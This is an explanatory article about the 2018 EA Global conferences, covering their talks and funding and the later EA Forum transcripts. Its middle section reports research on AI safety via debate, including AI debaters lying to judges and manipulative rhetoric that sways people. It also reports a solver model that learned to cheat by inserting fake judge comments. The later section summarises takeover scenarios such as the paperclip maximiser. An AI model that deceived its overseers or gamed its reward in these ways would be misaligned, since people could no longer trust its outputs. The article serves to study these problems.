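# The EA Global conferences of 2018 in San Francisco and London

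## How the two conferences worked and what record they left

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. Its members work on problems including malaria, factory farming and pandemics. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local EA groups, makes grants, runs an online discussion site called the EA Forum, and organises EA Global, the movement's main conference series. The series began in 2015, and by August 2025 CEA had run 24 of these conferences, by its own count in *10 Years of EA Global* (2025). The two 2018 conferences took place in San Francisco in June and in London in October.

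Some of the talks use four terms that need defining. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a collapse that civilisation never recovered from would count even if people survived it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. AI governance means the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. A person can care about any of these without the others, though many people in EA care about all four.

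### Who came and what they did

The San Francisco conference ran from 8 to 10 June at Bespoke, an events venue on Market Street. The London conference followed from 26 to 28 October at University College London, as the EA Newsletter (2018) had announced in June.

CEA admitted people by application. In announcing the dates, EA Global (2018) explained that the organisers wanted to give the limited places to the people who would gain most, meaning members who already understood EA well and wanted new skills, contacts, harder problems or a different job. They pointed newcomers to EA Global X, a set of regional conferences run by local groups, with one in the Netherlands at the end of June and one in Melbourne in mid-July. Speakers could therefore assume that the audience already accepted the basic project of doing the most good, so a talk that skips the premises isn't necessarily avoiding them.

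CEA reported 550 attendees in San Francisco in its July 2018 update, without a speaker count, and more than 600 in London, including over 40 speakers, in its update for October and November. The London theme was "Doing Good Globally", and the opening and closing talks there covered EA's global reach, coordination and the community's culture. The three conferences of 2017 had drawn about 1,200 people in total, according to EA Global staff's review of 2022, so average attendance rose from about 400 to about 575. Later conferences were much larger. Each of the 2022 conferences drew roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people, and London in 2025 drew 1,596, the most up to then, according to EA Global (2025).

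The planned programme for both events included paper presentations, seminars, workshops and "whiteboard sessions" (collaborative discussions between experts). It also included organised networking, social activities and office hours, which were set times when attendees could bring questions to a specialist. For San Francisco, the organisers invited abstracts for an academic poster session through the EA Newsletter when tickets had almost sold out.

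Jamie Harris, who had recently taken a full-time job at the Sentience Institute, an animal advocacy research group, reviewed the London conference in *Event Review* (Harris, 2018). Harris found it more exciting and less demoralising than the 2017 conference, and attributed this mostly to preparation. Harris had arranged nothing in advance in 2017, but had twelve meetings scheduled in 2018, partly through CEA's new system for one-to-one conversations, and found them among the most useful parts of the weekend. There were slightly fewer workshops than in 2017 and more meetups, which Harris found a bit too structured. The conference app had technical problems. Harris's assessment mentions talks only once, in a list with conversations and meetups. This is one insider's view, but it fits the organisers' stated aims, and it suggests that the recorded talks preserve a part of the event that some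 attendees cared about less.

Straight after the San Francisco conference, CEA hosted the Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of EA organisations, where participants discussed how to avoid groupthink and shared their experiences of hiring. The London conference was followed by a four-night retreat in Essex. EA Global (2018) described the retreat as invitation-only and intended for building relationships and discussing visions of the community's future.

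The funding also came from inside the network. In June the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that supports many EA organisations, renewed its grant to CEA with £2 million, partly for events. CEA disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant, was also one of its trustees. Beckstead and his colleagues Holden Karnofsky and Claire Zabel spoke at the San Francisco conference. Because of these ties, agreement between speakers at these events is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, though the ties don't make the speakers' arguments wrong.

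### The opening talk on staying curious

The San Francisco conference had the theme "stay curious". William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of CEA, opened it by asking how a movement with a goal can keep an open mind. In *How can effective altruism stay curious?*, MacAskill (2018) contrasted communities modelled on Sparta and Athens. The Spartan kind is like an army, with a single aim, enforced agreement on beliefs and values, and no doubt about whose views count. The Athenian kind prizes open argument and follows it wherever it leads.

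He guessed that most of his listeners would immediately pick Athens, and he gave reasons for that choice. An army may be marching towards the wrong goal. Certain beliefs may also become signs of membership. He gave the example of environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he thought "completely insane" in people who care so much about climate change. An Athenian community can also attract a wider range of people and is perhaps less prone to infighting.

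But he thought the tension was real, because philosophers are hopeless at doing things together. He described a group of them who took an hour to set off for a bar and then stopped outside it because no one had thought about opening the door. People who share beliefs and values trust each other more and coordinate better. They can hand each other tasks without checking the result, which removes what economists call the principal-agent problem.

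His explanation of why communities drift towards Sparta even when nobody wants that is the strongest part of the talk. Organisations prefer to hire people who see the world as they do. People who offer training or other help achieve more of what they value by helping those who would act as they would. As a community grows, its members don't all have time to scrutinise everything, so they have to defer to a few trusted people, whose beliefs then have a large influence.

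MacAskill's answer was to build "an army of philosophers". Members would unite around three abstract commitments and could disagree about most of what lies below them:

- to do as much good as possible, where others might settle for doing enough;
- to think scientifically and in a broadly Bayesian way, which means treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in;
- to count everyone equally and to treat wellbeing as among the most important things to promote.

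He added that the community needed strong norms of cooperation and a culture in which people feel safe voicing unusual views. He then proposed an experiment in which each person would take one belief that mattered a lot to them and spend part of the conference trying to believe the opposite. He compared this to simulated annealing, an optimisation method that sometimes takes a random step that looks worse, to avoid getting stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. His own candidate was his trust in simple, elegant philosophical theories over common-sense intuition. He said that reversing it would mean believing that his entire career had been a waste of time.

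He described the problem well, but his solutions look weak. The pressures he named work through hiring, training and deference, and a weekend of imagining the opposite changes none of them. The abstract commitments don't obviously help either, because an employer choosing between two candidates who both count everyone equally will still tend to prefer the one who agrees about what to work on. He offered only his impression that the community already did "really well" on the norms of cooperation.

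In his closing talk (2018), MacAskill also urged listeners not to become too attached to their current views, partly because prominent members of the community had changed their minds on crucial considerations before.

### From the stage to the page

CEA filmed talks and put the videos on YouTube. It published lightly edited transcripts on effectivealtruism.org, a website that introduces the movement, then copied them to the EA Forum. Most EA Global talks have a recording and many have a full transcript, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Effective Altruism Global*.

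The talk transcripts were lightly edited. In the opening talk, an "um" remains in the story about the bar. MacAskill also introduces some examples of beliefs that are common in EA and that listeners might try to reverse, and later refers back to "the list", but no list appears in either the effectivealtruism.org version or his transcript on the Forum. It was presumably on a slide. Readers who want to know which shared beliefs he thought worth doubting in 2018 have to try the video.

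Some London talks have no written version. One is MacAskill's presentation with Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Andreas Mogensen about the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where they worked. The Forum entry for *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) consists of a short notice that CEA plans to post a transcript but hasn't created one yet, with an invitation for volunteers to make one. The institute's website lists the talk as *Our Goals and Research* (2018), with the words "Transcript to follow".

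### Why the dates mislead

Thirty posts from the EA Global account on the Forum are dated 8 June 2018, the first day of the San Francisco conference, but CEA cannot have published them that day.

At the start of July CEA was still promising videos "over the next few months". The opening talk was out by 7 August. In its August update, CEA mentioned the talk's release and reported that the redesigned Forum was in closed beta, with only CEA staff testing it. By early September CEA was uploading two videos a week, at which rate thirty recordings would take about fifteen weeks. The new Forum went into open beta in mid-October, and Gertler's *Welcome to the new forum!* (2018) is dated 7 November.

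An older version of the Forum existed in June, so this timeline doesn't settle the matter by itself, but the account's joining date and the posts' timestamps nearly do. The EA Forum profile of the account that carries these posts gives a joining date of December 2018. Of the thirty posts, 23 are timestamped 07:15 UTC, which was a quarter past midnight in San Francisco, hours before anyone would have been on stage. MacAskill's closing talk is timestamped just after noon on the opening day.

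The most likely explanation is that CEA posted the transcripts in bulk, in December 2018 or later, and backdated them to match the event. CEA seems never to have announced this. The footer on effectivealtruism.org's copy of the opening talk advertises a London conference "this October", so that copy is older than the Forum's.

CEA's monthly updates have a milder form of the same problem. The August update is dated 1 August but describes a meeting of 10–12 August as having already happened. The update dated 1 November mentions a post by Aaron Gertler on the new Forum's features, apparently his welcome post of 7 November. Their dates are reliable only to the month.

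The 8 June date is close enough for establishing when someone made an argument, but it is wrong, probably by half a year or more, as the date when Forum users could first read it there. Most of the thirty posts have between 9 and 11 points, and they have four comments in total. These numbers reflect the late posting of a batch of old transcripts on a new website, and are a poor measure of how audiences at the conference received the talks.

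### What the published talks were about

The same thirty posts give a rough picture of the subjects covered at San Francisco. They are grouped by subject below, based only on their titles, and a few placements are debatable, such as counting "Personhood initiatives" as a talk about animals.

| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Animals: farming, wild animals, meat substitutes, advocacy | 7 |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | 4 |
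| Personal effectiveness | 4 |
| The EA movement: how it reasons and what work it needs | 4 |
| Giving, aid and poverty | 3 |
| The far future, international security and surveillance | 3 |
| Fireside chats (interviews on stage) | 3 |
| AI, by title | 1 |
| Lightning talks on mixed subjects | 1 |

Judging by titles, animals were the most common subject by a wide margin. There were talks on ending factory farming and on growing meat without slaughter, and two on the suffering of wild animals, which few conferences of any kind would have covered. Four talks were about running one's own life better, with titles on planning, habits and values. AI appears in only one title, that of a session by Jade Leung and Seth Baum on existing institutions. Its true share was higher, since it also came up in the fireside chats and in Ben Garfinkel's talk on surveillance, but EA Global in 2018 was not mainly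 an AI conference.

The count comes from the Forum's listing of posts for June 2018. It leaves out sessions CEA did not record, probably including most of the whiteboard sessions, workshops, office hours and meetups, and it may leave out some recorded talks too. Neither Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appears in the thirty titles, but this is poor evidence that they had no sessions.

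The London conference is even harder to reconstruct this way. Only five of the account's posts are dated October, all on the 26th, and four of them have a one-minute reading time, which fits a placeholder much better than a talk. The five don't include two London talks on AI that have published transcripts, one by the philosopher Amanda Askell and one by Garfinkel, so a search by conference date will miss them.

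## Alignment: training AI by debate before human judges

Amanda Askell's London talk seems to be the only published talk from either conference mainly about a method of AI alignment. The written version, *AI safety needs social scientists* (Askell 2019), is dated 4 March. Askell had recently finished a doctorate in philosophy and worked on AI policy at OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019), she was also working on how to find and train good human judges for debate. In this training method, two AI agents argue over a question and a person picks the winner.

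### Why rules and simple feedback fall short

Askell began with the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". People easily recognise that knocking someone over while shaking their hand breaks this rule, and that pushing someone to the ground to save them from a car doesn't. A programmer who gave the rule to a computer would also have to specify what people leave unsaid, such as how to recognise harm and when it is justified. She compared this with self-driving cars, whose engineers can't just write "stop at stop signs" but must also train the car to recognise the signs. She argued that everyday cases are difficult too, not only philosophers' puzzles about whom to sacrifice.

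People could instead teach the system by demonstrating what they want, but some behaviour is too hard to demonstrate. They could also approve or disapprove of what the system does, which works until its behaviour becomes too complex to judge. Askell said she couldn't tell, for example, whether a large set of industrial robots was doing a good job overall. She expected human feedback to get worse once AI passed the human level, when good feedback would matter most.

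To address this, she proposed splitting a hard question into parts that a person can check. Someone who can't assess the whole factory may still know whether a small action by one robot will have a particular small result. Similarly, although people can't tell an AI assistant everything they want, they can tell it that saving them 20 minutes is better than saving them 10.

Each interaction with a person would be short, but Askell couldn't rule out needing millions to tens of millions of them, by analogy with programs that learned to play games. AlphaGo Zero played nearly 5 million games of the board game Go in training, and OpenAI Five played 180 years of the video game Dota 2 per day. Learning people's reasons would reduce the number of interactions needed. If a system has learned roughly how much people like to eat at a meal, for example, researchers don't need to ask them whether they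 would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs.

### How the debate game works

Debate is a way to collect those reasons. The two agents take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents are only trying to win, whereas people in an ordinary discussion often learn from each other and change their answers.

In Askell's example, someone wants a bike but doesn't want to read all the reviews. The red agent recommends a red road bike, and the blue agent recommends a blue fixie, which has a single fixed gear. Red then says that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. This matters more to the buyer than the $100 the fixie would save, so blue has no true argument left that would change the verdict. Blue could lie, but Askell assumed that red would point out the lie. After enough debates, blue should learn that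 it can't win from this point and concede, and the system will have found the reason that matters to this buyer.

Training would work much as it does for Go. Each statement is a move, the possible debates branch like the possible games, and the judge's verdict decides who wins. The judge sees only one of these possible debates. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Geoffrey Irving and his OpenAI colleague Askell published shortly before the talk's transcript came out, explains why one may be enough. In its example, two agents debate whether a traveller should holiday in Alaska or Bali. The agent arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska agent is good at predicting which arguments win, it has already used its best one, so its defeat is evidence that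 other objections to Bali would have failed too.

The bike example is an easy case because one fact settles the matter and the buyer sees at once why it is important. It is much less clear what happens when the judge can't follow the argument that exposes a lie.

### The threshold for judges

Askell's main hypothesis was that debate magnifies a judge's strengths and flaws. A judge who is rational enough and doesn't want to be biased will correct herself when an agent tells her that her last decision showed a well-known cognitive bias, and training will continue with a better signal. But if a judge responds to appeals to her worst instincts, she will reward the agent that makes them, and the agents will learn to make more. Askell suggested that debate improves judges above some threshold of rationality and goodness and makes those below it worse.

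She called this speculative, and in the paper Irving and Askell described the threshold as "only intuition". They noted that the region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

Askell related the hypothesis to work on amplification, a proposal by her OpenAI colleague Paul Christiano. He explained it in an interview that October. At the start of training, a person is smarter than the AI and can oversee it directly. As the AI approaches human ability, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, so that together they are still smarter than the AI they are training. Copies of the improved AI then become the next assistants, and by the end the person does very little. Christiano hoped that each step would preserve alignment. Irving and Askell described debate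 as a modified version of this method, and it seems that in both, an early human mistake could carry over into what follows.

If the threshold exists, the success of debate depends on a fact about people that machine-learning researchers aren't trained to discover, so Askell appealed for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists. She wanted to know how well people judge without training, how to tell good judges from bad ones, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. She also asked whether training, better phrasing or working in groups would help. Her model was Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters, people whose predictions are consistently more accurate than other people's, and she hoped to find or train "Superjudges". When OpenAI announced the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), it said it planned to hire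 social scientists to work on this full time.

### Trials with people playing the AI

Language models good enough to hold a debate didn't exist in 2018, so people played the agents. When a questioner asked whether she was "faking the AI", Askell said yes. She thought a good trial had to meet five conditions:

- the experimenters can verify the right answer, and so can score the judge;
- a false answer is plausible, because otherwise the judge succeeds too easily;
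- there is some evidence on which to ground the argument;
- the debaters don't give themselves away by stuttering, for instance, since an AI wouldn't;
- the debaters know more than the judge, as a very capable AI would.

She also wanted questions that involve people's biases, questions about probabilities, extracts that represent the whole debate fairly, a manageable level of difficulty and plenty of data. She admitted that these aims conflict. A plausible false answer makes a question harder. Arguments about probability are important but hard for people to evaluate. Debaters who know far more than the judge are hard to find, which limits the data. Irving and Askell added that a full proof of the answer must be too long for the debate, since otherwise an honest debater could write it out.

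Askell showed two trials. In one, two debaters saw a picture of a dog while the judge saw a blank screen. One debater had to tell the truth and the other had to lie. They could mark areas of the picture and describe them, but the judge saw only the outlines. The honest debater marked a long, floppy ear. The liar marked a smaller part of it and called it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replied that the cat's head would then have to be in an area that showed only brick, and after one more exchange the liar resigned.

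At the end of this game, each player can reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence the judge knows is true. One pixel can be enough because the honest player can force the disagreement onto smaller and smaller areas. Irving and Askell wrote that honest players won most of the time in informal play, but they didn't trust the result. A judge could spoil the game by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming details, which is much harder for someone inventing a cat than for someone looking at a real dog.

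In the other trial, the debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". Both knew the field and privately agreed on the answer, but one had to claim that a fast algorithm existed. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The decisive argument concerned amplitudes, the numbers whose squares give the probabilities of a quantum computer's possible states. The liar's algorithm took a small amount from one amplitude and added it to another. The honest debater objected that this step breaks the rule that the squares must add up to one. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy the rule, but moving 0.1 from the second to the first gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98.

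Askell said that people seemed to update in the right direction, but that there wasn't enough data to be sure. According to Irving and Askell, everyone who judged the quantum debate identified the liar. They said an earlier expert debate, on another question in theoretical computer science, went wrong. Even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding of the question. They fixed this by letting the judge ask questions. The evidence at the time was an informal picture game and these two expert debates. Irving and Askell also worried that people may be worse at lying than a trained AI would be, which would make honesty look stronger than it is.

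### Questions from the audience

Many of the questions were about the judges. One person asked who would evaluate them, and on what basis. Askell replied that before training began, the experimenters would test judges on questions with verifiable answers, then give the chosen ones the real work. This assumes that skill at judging carries over from questions with known answers to questions without them, which she herself listed as unknown.

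Another questioner asked about trolls and mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that "went dark very quickly" after its public release. Askell said that the judgments would come from a vetted and trained pool, not from anyone online who wanted to take part. The questioner asked whether the project would have to grow beyond such a pool, given so many bikes and so many local hills. Askell accepted that there was a trade-off and said that the project should grow only as far as the judgments stayed good, because more data from a badly biased judge may not help.

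Irving and Askell later estimated that the work might take thousands to tens of thousands of people. Ten thousand people would each have to make a thousand judgments to reach ten million. That looks feasible for a paid workforce, but hardly for a small group of superjudges.

### Whether Christiano or MIRI spoke in 2018

The surviving record shows no talk by Christiano at either 2018 conference, although his amplification proposal was well known and, according to the paper's acknowledgements, he took part in the expert debates. It also shows none by staff of MIRI, the alignment research institute. The EA Forum's topic page lists Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as past EA Global speakers but doesn't give years. Askell's talk is the only session by OpenAI staff in the published listings and transcripts.

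Christiano gave his best-known EA Global talk a year later. The transcript, Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, is dated 3 April 2020, but that is not when he spoke. In his post *AI alignment landscape*, he linked to a talk he had given at EA Global 2019, without naming the city. This is almost certainly the same talk, because the post and the transcript's abstract describe the same argument about "intent alignment", or getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

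Christiano and MIRI's staff may still have led unrecorded sessions in 2018.

### What language-model debaters have shown

Language models can now play the debaters, and researchers have run many of the experiments that Askell wanted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would have known well. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Most read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Everyone chose between two statements before and after the debate or questioning, so guessing would score about 50%.

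| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for single judges and for both kinds of voting are statistically significant, but the single judges' gain is less impressive because they started well below chance, so even random guessing would have raised their score. Their percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people ending up right, which isn't clearly better than chance. The voting results are stronger, and they bear on Askell's question about groups. Discussion didn't help, as groups who talked the debate over scored 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

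Carro and colleagues also found a way to pick out better judgments without knowing the truth. When they kept only the judgments in which people were at least 75 out of 100 confident, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%.

An earlier experiment tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in both groups. With a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a judge was right and the adviser argued the opposite, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

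But people also respond to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless length, jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have less effect. This selection seems fair enough for assessing debate as a training method, because an agent trained to win would search for manipulations that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the major problems for debate.

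The nearest thing to a test of Askell's threshold used AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, which is the pattern Askell feared. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A false belief is also only a rough stand-in for irrationality or bad values, so the threshold remains a guess.

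Askell's condition that debaters know more than the judge has held up better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on coding and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and another could criticise it. Criticism helped in the three of five pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing.

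In the experiments with human judges, nobody had trained the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with a weaker AI as the judge. One agent solved maths problems and the other criticised the solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat, often by inserting fake comments from the judge. With a critic, it didn't learn to cheat this way, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Unlike these maths problems, questions about human values mostly don't have answers that anyone can check.

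The training also did not match Askell's bike example, in which the losing agent learns to concede. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A losing agent gives up nothing by continuing to argue, and a fallible judge will sometimes let it win. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Irving and Askell had suggested allowing ties, which they expected to be common between strong players if honesty was the winning strategy. When Kenton and colleagues allowed ties in preliminary runs, the results were no better than without a critic.

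## Whether AI and the long-term future should come first

In appealing for social scientists, Askell assumed that AI was worth devoting their careers to. At the San Francisco conference, several speakers had argued for prioritizing AI and the long-term future. In London, Ben Garfinkel asked how good the arguments for this were.

### The case made in San Francisco

In the *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018), Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours observed that EA had moved towards existential risk since 2012 without finding many new arguments for it. Beckstead mostly agreed. He said progress in AI had become more tangible, but the case had already been good enough, and he regretted that the community, himself included, hadn't acted on it sooner. He thought money spent early on building the field would have done more good than the last dollars EA was likely to spend. He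 attributed the delay to social discomfort, as the idea had seemed crazy and he had wondered what people would think.

He had also changed his mind somewhat about epistemic humility, or how far to defer to others' opinions. About five years earlier he had compared people to thermometers of unknown quality. When the readings differ, you should combine them, giving more weight to the reliable ones, rather than just trust your own. He still believed this. But he had also recommended explaining your view to others and thinking twice if only "some weird niche of people" accepted it, and he now trusted that test less. He argued that fields organise around methods that have worked, and that much of Christiano's writing on alignment doesn't look like a machine-learning paper, so it can sound like pseudoscience to researchers even if it is right.

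That plausibly explains how a field could miss something important. Accepting it also weakens one of the few outside checks on the community's beliefs, so the arguments have to be better.

Beckstead added that the case for work on AI and biosecurity didn't depend on counting future generations. He had estimated that its expected cost per life saved was close to that of the best ways of helping people in general, but he didn't give the figures on stage.

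In the *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had been looking for something that could absorb almost unlimited money and still improve humanity's long-term prospects. It had provisionally chosen technology for quickly developing vaccines and treatments against pandemics, at a guessed cost of $245 trillion per extinction prevented. He said that the cost per death averted, counting only people alive today, was roughly in the range of GiveWell's top charities, though he called the analysis very questionable. Divided among 7 billion people, $245 trillion is $35,000 each, well above the few thousand dollars usually quoted for those charities. He was presumably also counting deaths in smaller pandemics.

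Counting future people creates a different problem. Preventing extinction might be worth 7 billion lives or, in Karnofsky's example, a number with sixty zeros, and whichever figure you choose "ends up taking over the whole model". Open Philanthropy therefore planned to divide its money into buckets based on different assumptions, including a "long-termist" bucket and a "near-termist" one, and to compare grants mainly within each. Karnofsky could imagine betting everything on one cause, perhaps in 30 years, but not soon, because he wanted to be able to change his mind.

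He was nevertheless increasingly excited about the long-termist work. Economic growth of 1 to 3% a year feels normal, but it has lasted only about ten generations. Advanced AI might make growth far faster, while nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics had created ways to go extinct that barely existed a century earlier. He concluded that we might be living in the most important hundred years in history. The timing matters because a vast future is a reason to act now only if acting now can affect it.

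Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and now funded work on existential risk, said in the *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018) that the field was making great progress, but "against an unknown deadline". He had first been convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI able to improve its own design could rapidly become too capable for anyone to switch off. He still thought this could happen by accident in a laboratory. But he had since given some weight to a messier possibility, in which deep learning produces systems at or above the human level that don't understand themselves well enough to improve quickly. He expected this to be destabilising even without a sudden takeoff, because humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet.

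The largest numbers came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, he calculated what a technological civilisation might do within a few thousand years. It could take apart Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, then launch self-copying probes of about 30 grams, plus fuel for slowing down, at every galaxy within reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 160 million galaxies, and the fastest could reach about 4 billion. Even his most demanding scenario for the small probes needed only six hours of the Sun's output. The calculation shows how much might be at stake, but not that anyone alive today can affect the outcome.

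Two London sessions may have discussed this further, but neither has a published transcript. One was the Global Priorities Institute presentation by MacAskill and colleagues on 27 October, and the other was a talk by Rose Hadshar.

### Garfinkel's missing premise

Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought it was time to take stock because AI had become prominent in career advice and in the community's culture, and people were changing careers to work on it. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2019) begins with an argument that he thought many people found intuitive, given in the first three steps below. The other steps state what else must be true to conclude that AI should come first.

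1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on today's world alone.
2. Technology will probably make the future very different from the present.
3. AI is among the technologies likely to change it most.
4. People who work on AI now can change how it turns out, in a way that lasts and that they can foresee will be good.
5. They can do more good this way than by working on anything else.
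6. Therefore, work on AI is the best use of resources now.

Garfinkel found the first three steps convincing, but he objected that they cover only how much AI will matter, not whether anyone can influence its course. Step 4 concerns this ability, which he called leverage. Leverage requires that more than one outcome is possible, that the outcome lasts once it is settled, and that people can tell beforehand which outcome is better.

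Few of the great technologies of the past seem to have offered this. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well, with foreseeable effects that would still be visible today. It isn't clear that the Englishman could have done much. The same goes for people who worked early on electricity, steel or the wheel.

### Three routes to lasting influence

The first route Garfinkel considered was instability. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, which could shift power between them, make attack easier relative to defence or increase the risk of accidental escalation. Governments might misread each other while the technology is changing quickly. Unemployment or inequality could damage institutions at home, and terrorists might gain new weapons. Garfinkel found many of these concerns plausible and thought they deserved far more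 research, but nobody had done enough work to know whether AI would be destabilising at all. He also argued that a war of middling size by historical standards might have little effect on the very long run, though he admitted this sounded callous. To matter from a longtermist perspective, a conflict would have to permanently change the course of civilisation.

He was more doubtful about lock-in, the idea that early decisions about AI could fix some feature of the world for a very long time. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War still shape the world, and the major religions have lasted for thousands of years. But he could think of few other examples that had lasted even for centuries, and fewer where people could have known at the time what would be good. Anyone who fixes one feature of the world while everything else changes has to guess how it will work in circumstances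 they can't picture. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon, even if progress was quick.

A questioner objected that AI may be a different kind of technology from the steam engine because it solves problems. Garfinkel partly agreed. He found it fairly plausible that, over a long enough period, people would keep handing responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But if this took, say, a thousand years, he doubted that work done in 2018 would have much influence on it.

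Garfinkel spent the most time on accidents. It is hard to design AI systems that behave as intended in all circumstances, and the fear is that a failure in a more powerful system could derail civilisation. The main sources for this concern were Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Garfinkel described a typical story in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its owner, who runs a paperclip factory, tells it to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

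He complained that there was very little literature, that most of it predated the rise of deep learning, and that it relied on vague concepts such as "optimization power". Many AI researchers who came across summaries of the argument found it implausible, and he thought this was some evidence against it. Beckstead had concluded nearly the opposite four months earlier.

He also had trouble relating the story to real systems. He doubted that one system would make such a leap. The factory owner receives a finished superintelligence and then gives it a goal, whereas machine learning developers usually provide a goal or feedback first, and the system becomes capable by learning from it. People can't write down their preferences precisely, but they also can't write down how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, and machines had learned to do both. He cautioned that he wasn't a technical researcher,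 though technical researchers had told him they shared some of these concerns.

### How large a bet

Garfinkel still did not advise people against working on AI. He knew of no cause with a decisive argument that working on it would shape the long-term future. Nuclear war at least had a minimum level of risk that he could estimate, because it could plainly happen this century and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure of an eventual recovery. He couldn't set a similar minimum for AI, but he thought it was possibly the most promising area, because there were plausible ways to have an influence and probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on the long-term problems.

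Garfinkel's question was how large a bet EA should make on AI, which received only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants. Karnofsky had put the organisation's total giving at a bit over $100 million a year, so AI would have received around $5 million a year if Garfinkel meant the share of money and the share was steady. Garfinkel thought that examining the case for AI could be especially valuable because it might shape EA's priorities for years. He recommended asking people who worried about AI exactly why they did, and publishing their answers, since many good reasons seemed not to have been written down. Sceptical researchers could help by writing simple blog posts. He was reluctant to recommend substantive government policies, beyond building more expertise and communicating better with companies.

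He also asked the community to check its own reasoning about AI, because the subject is fun to talk about, outsiders with doubts may fear sounding ignorant, and no one gets prompt feedback on the far future. He suggested watching for "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI stays constant while their reasons for it change. Asked if he had seen this happen, he gave himself as an example, since he had first worried about accidents and now gave more weight to instability. Tallinn's account of his own views shows a milder version, since he added new scenarios but kept the old one. Justification drift is hard to interpret, because people also change their reasons as they learn about a subject. It would be more worrying if the old reasons had failed and nobody had become less confident.

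### Replies on the Forum and LessWrong

Some readers at first mistook the transcript for an official statement by CEA, whose name was on the account that posted it. One commenter's friend was "thoroughly surprised and confused". CEA added Garfinkel's name to the headline and renamed the account.

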